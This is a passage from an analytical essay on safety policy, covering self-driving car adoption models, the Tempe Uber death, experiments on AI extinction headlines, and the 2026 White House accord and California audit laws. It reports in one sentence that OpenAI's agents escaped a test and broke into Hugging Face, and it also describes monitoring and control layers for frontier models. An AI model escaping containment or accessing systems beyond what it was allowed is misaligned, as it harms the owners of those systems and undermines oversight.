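where *D* is the number of road deaths without self-driving cars, *s* is the share of miles that the cars drive, and *a* is their safety advantage. If *D* stays at 37,000, about the figure for 2016, and both *s* and *a* rise in a straight line, early release saves about 780,000 lives and late release about 400,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's, whose scenario has people traveling more each year, but early release is ahead by almost the same ratio.

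In this rough version, almost all the advantage of early release comes from starting adoption 20 years sooner. Only about 7% of the lives saved come in the first 15 years, while the cars are still improving. Whether use makes the cars improve faster doesn't matter much, because early release would still save about 760,000 lives if the early cars took until 2040 to become nearly perfect.

The estimate therefore depends on people using the early cars. If everyone refused them until 2035, and adoption then took 40 years, early release would save about 410,000 lives, hardly more than waiting would. But Shariff's results don't suggest that everyone would refuse. If 11% of people would ride in a car that is 10% safer, there would be enough passengers for about the first five years of the rough version, and by then the cars would be much safer.

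In practice, nobody can confirm a 10% advantage before release, because the test would take billions of miles. A regulator who adopted the early-release policy would have to rely on indirect evidence and might approve a car that was worse than human drivers.

Kalra doesn't recommend releasing cars as soon as they are slightly better than people. She warned that a backlash against a crash could halt the industry, perhaps causing the greatest loss of life of all, and thought the right standard was probably somewhere between slightly better than people and nearly perfect. In the rough version, a halt immediately after launch would have to last about 15 years to cancel the benefit of early release, even if the cars were nearly perfect when they returned. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle company, and says he had no influence on the report.

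So far, the United States has followed neither scenario. Waymo's cars are much more than 10% safer than human drivers on the streets where they operate, but the 4 million miles they drive each week make up less than 0.01% of American driving.

### What followed the death in Tempe

An early test of Kalra's worry came on March 18, 2018, when an Uber test car with a safety driver killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Fortune (2018) reported from the preliminary investigation that the car's sensors had detected her about six seconds before the impact. The software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. It determined that emergency braking was needed 1.3 seconds before the impact, but the car's automatic braking was switched off.

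Public confidence fell quickly. In December 2017, the motoring organization AAA found that 63% of American drivers would be too afraid to ride in a driverless car. In April 2018 the figure was 73%, according to Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*. In January, 33% of Americans thought driverless cars were safer than human drivers and 36% thought they were less safe, according to Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents*. After the death, that 3-point gap grew to 23 points.

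Hurwitz's *Automated Vehicle Failure* reports a survey of 1,409 people that happened to begin about two weeks before Herzberg's death and continued until the end of April. Trust, acceptance and perceived safety all fell after she died. Other events could have contributed, including a crash involving Tesla's driving technology, but since the questions stayed the same, this is good evidence that her death changed opinion at least for some weeks.

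Uber's fatal crash in Tempe in 2018 and Cruise's accident in 2023 did far more damage to the companies responsible than to self-driving technology. The Uber crash is weak evidence of a lasting setback, because people were less afraid of self-driving cars after it than they had been in early 2017, when AAA found that 78% of US drivers were afraid to ride in one. Uber suspended its tests in Tempe, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto, according to the Pew Research Center, but in 2020 Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, whose metropolitan area includes Tempe. After the 2023 accident, Cruise stopped running robotaxis while Waymo went on expanding.

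Herzberg's death may have delayed Waymo's growth by a year or two, since nobody knows how quickly the company would have grown if she had lived. Two accidents that each hurt one person are also weak evidence of how the public would react to a fault that killed 50 people in a day.

The Tempe crash also doesn't quite match Kalra's fear of a backlash against a relatively safe car. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately and supervised its safety drivers poorly, and that Arizona's transportation department had not overseen testing well enough. Herzberg died during a test, so a stricter standard for selling rides to the public would not have saved her, but better supervision of testing might have.

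### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Critics often argue that warnings about human extinction from AI draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography, and that this suits the companies building it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this argument in three experiments.

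They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely the harms are, and how much they would matter.

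The extinction headlines did what one would expect. They raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on concern about present harms was mixed:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | Up 0.18 (February) | Up 0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | Up 0.36 (May) | Up 0.07 |
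| Their impact (1 to 10) | Down 0.42 (May) | Up 0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi correct for the many hypotheses they tested, only the rise of 0.18 is clearly significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result that looks like distraction, narrowly misses significance, and the larger June experiment didn't reproduce it. Judging by the published significance level, a fall of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with the June result. In every group, people also thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophes.

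A few alarming headlines don't seem to make ordinary readers care less about present harms, but the experiments can't show what years of such headlines do. Participants can also give every danger the highest rating, while legislatures have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the finding as evidence about individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It discusses the experiments alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas have made documented harms less visible.

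The argument about institutions also has gaps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into steps, one of which is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction. Even if the talk did bring in money, that money did not necessarily reduce efforts to address present harms.

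Government documents give mixed evidence on whether concern about catastrophe has crowded out other AI risks. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs. The White House accord of September 2026 is narrower, listing risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that get into systems they shouldn't. Concern about catastrophe could explain the narrower list, but so could a large AI break-in two months earlier.

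Talk of extinction may have less influence than either side supposes. *From catastrophic to concrete*, by the Centre for Future Generations and two partner organizations, argues that such messages have not produced lasting public pressure, and that people worry more when they hear about nearer harms, such as losing their jobs. The groups want to mobilize the public, so they have an interest in finding a better message, but their claim fits Hoes and Gilardi's ratings.

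### From the July break-in to the December deadlines

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. By December, six companies had promised to hire outside auditors, California had passed two laws on AI audits, and Anthropic had delayed training its next model. Some of these changes were already under way before the break-in, so they can't be credited entirely to it and the debate that followed.

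In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models. In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but said that the rules had to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do. LAist reported that an expert panel's draft report then recommended that independent outsiders evaluate advanced models and that the state consider protecting whistleblowers. Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 1047, said he was considering which of the panel's recommendations to put in a smaller bill, SB 53. The bill's text, in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), notes that large developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some didn't report enough to protect the public.

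The audit bills came next, though both predate the break-in. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 covers how outside organizations can check whether AI models comply with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. The state Senate had passed SB 813 by 31 votes to 7 before an Assembly committee considered it on July 1, according to that committee's *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 had reached the Senate by 2025, when the California Senate Judiciary Committee described a version that would require auditors to enroll with the state from January 2027 and would give people a way to report misconduct by auditors.

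The break-in therefore can't explain why legislators wrote the bills. Newsom had vetoed an AI safety bill before, and the break-in may have made him more willing to sign these. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, linked the need for oversight to the public's growing awareness of the risks. But the vote was 31 to 7, so the bill probably had a good chance anyway. California is a fairly clear case of debate changing the rules before a disaster, because the panel and the smaller bill grew out of an argument about harms that were still mostly hypothetical.

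The White House had also moved before July. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, seemingly in response to their hacking abilities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It asks each company for four layers of control:

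1. Internal controls monitor the model during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The debate after July probably influenced this text. The first layer requires companies to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ...", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A one-page agreement would be unlikely to include that requirement if no model had recently done this.

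Debate can also lead to a mild measure that prevents a stronger one. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees the accord as a move toward lighter regulation amid growing calls for stricter rules, and Trump described it as self-policing. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. However, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the accord says that its steps might later become law. The voluntary version will have been useful practice if they do, but it may have served mainly to calm people down if they don't.

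The causes of the companies' own delays are less clear. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's results in internal tests, but a company under less scrutiny might have released it anyway. Amodei said that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. The cause could have been public pressure or concerns that Anthropic would have had without it.

| Change | Before the break-in | In December 2026 | Likely effect of the break-in and later debate |
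|---|---|---|---|
| California's audit laws | Both bills were already moving through the legislature. | Newsom has signed both. | Small, perhaps a push toward signing |
| White House accord | Trump had ordered voluntary reviews in June. | Companies are to hire an auditor by December 31. | Probably large, at least on the wording |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI already tested its models before release. | OpenAI has not released it. | Unclear, since test results gave a sufficient reason |
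| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic had not announced one. | Training is to start in January. | Unclear |

Government officials met the companies on December 3 to set deadlines for the accord. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by the same day. These deadlines make it possible to check whether the companies keep their promises, though it is too early to know whether the audits will find anything.

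### Does debate make testing better or worse?

Public anger gives a company a reason to hide faults. Suppose a company discovers a fault that will cost it *S* if it comes clean, and there is a chance *q* that outsiders will find the fault anyway. If they do, the company pays the same cost plus a penalty *P* for hiding it. Disclosure is the cheaper choice only when

*q(S + P) > S*, so *P > S(1 − q)/q*.

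If outsiders find one hidden fault in four, the penalty for hiding a fault must be more than three times the cost of the fault itself to deter a company from hiding it. If public outrage doubles that cost, the penalty has to double too. Cruise didn't tell officials that its car had dragged a woman. It had strong reasons to fear the reaction, though its own lawyers found no intentional deception. A regulator can respond by being more lenient about faults that companies report and punishing concealment much more severely.

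Debate can also produce rules aimed at the last scandal. The accord's sentence about hacking might be an example, but the accord also covers biological and chemical threats, which played no part in the July break-in. After Tempe, the NTSB asked the federal road safety agency to require a safety self-assessment from every company that tests a developmental driving system on public roads, rather than calling only for test cars to keep their automatic brakes on. Such assessments could reveal faults quite unlike Uber's. Both scandals led to fairly general measures, perhaps because engineers and investigators had helped to interpret what had happened.

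False alarms may do slower damage by making later caution harder to defend. OpenAI has cited its excessive caution over GPT-2 when explaining why it now prefers to learn from use, though this is one company's account of its own change of policy. It is reasonable to trust a source less after it has been wrong, but a mistake to also stop listening to different people with better evidence.

The benefits are easier to document, at least on paper. Debate has led to more disclosure in California, where the legislature found voluntary reporting inconsistent, and to outside testing under both the state laws and the accord. But the accord sets no common test method and names no common auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and an easy test. California's register is a partial remedy, since it is meant to hold auditors to standards of independence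 and integrity. The version of AB 1405 in the California Legislature's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* would also require auditors to describe their methods in enough detail for a third party to judge them.

Public debate has done least to give outsiders the power to stop a release. California's motor vehicle department could suspend Cruise's permits, but under the accord, an auditor who finds a frontier model unsafe reports only to the company and its board. The accord gives nobody outside the company the authority to keep the model off the market.
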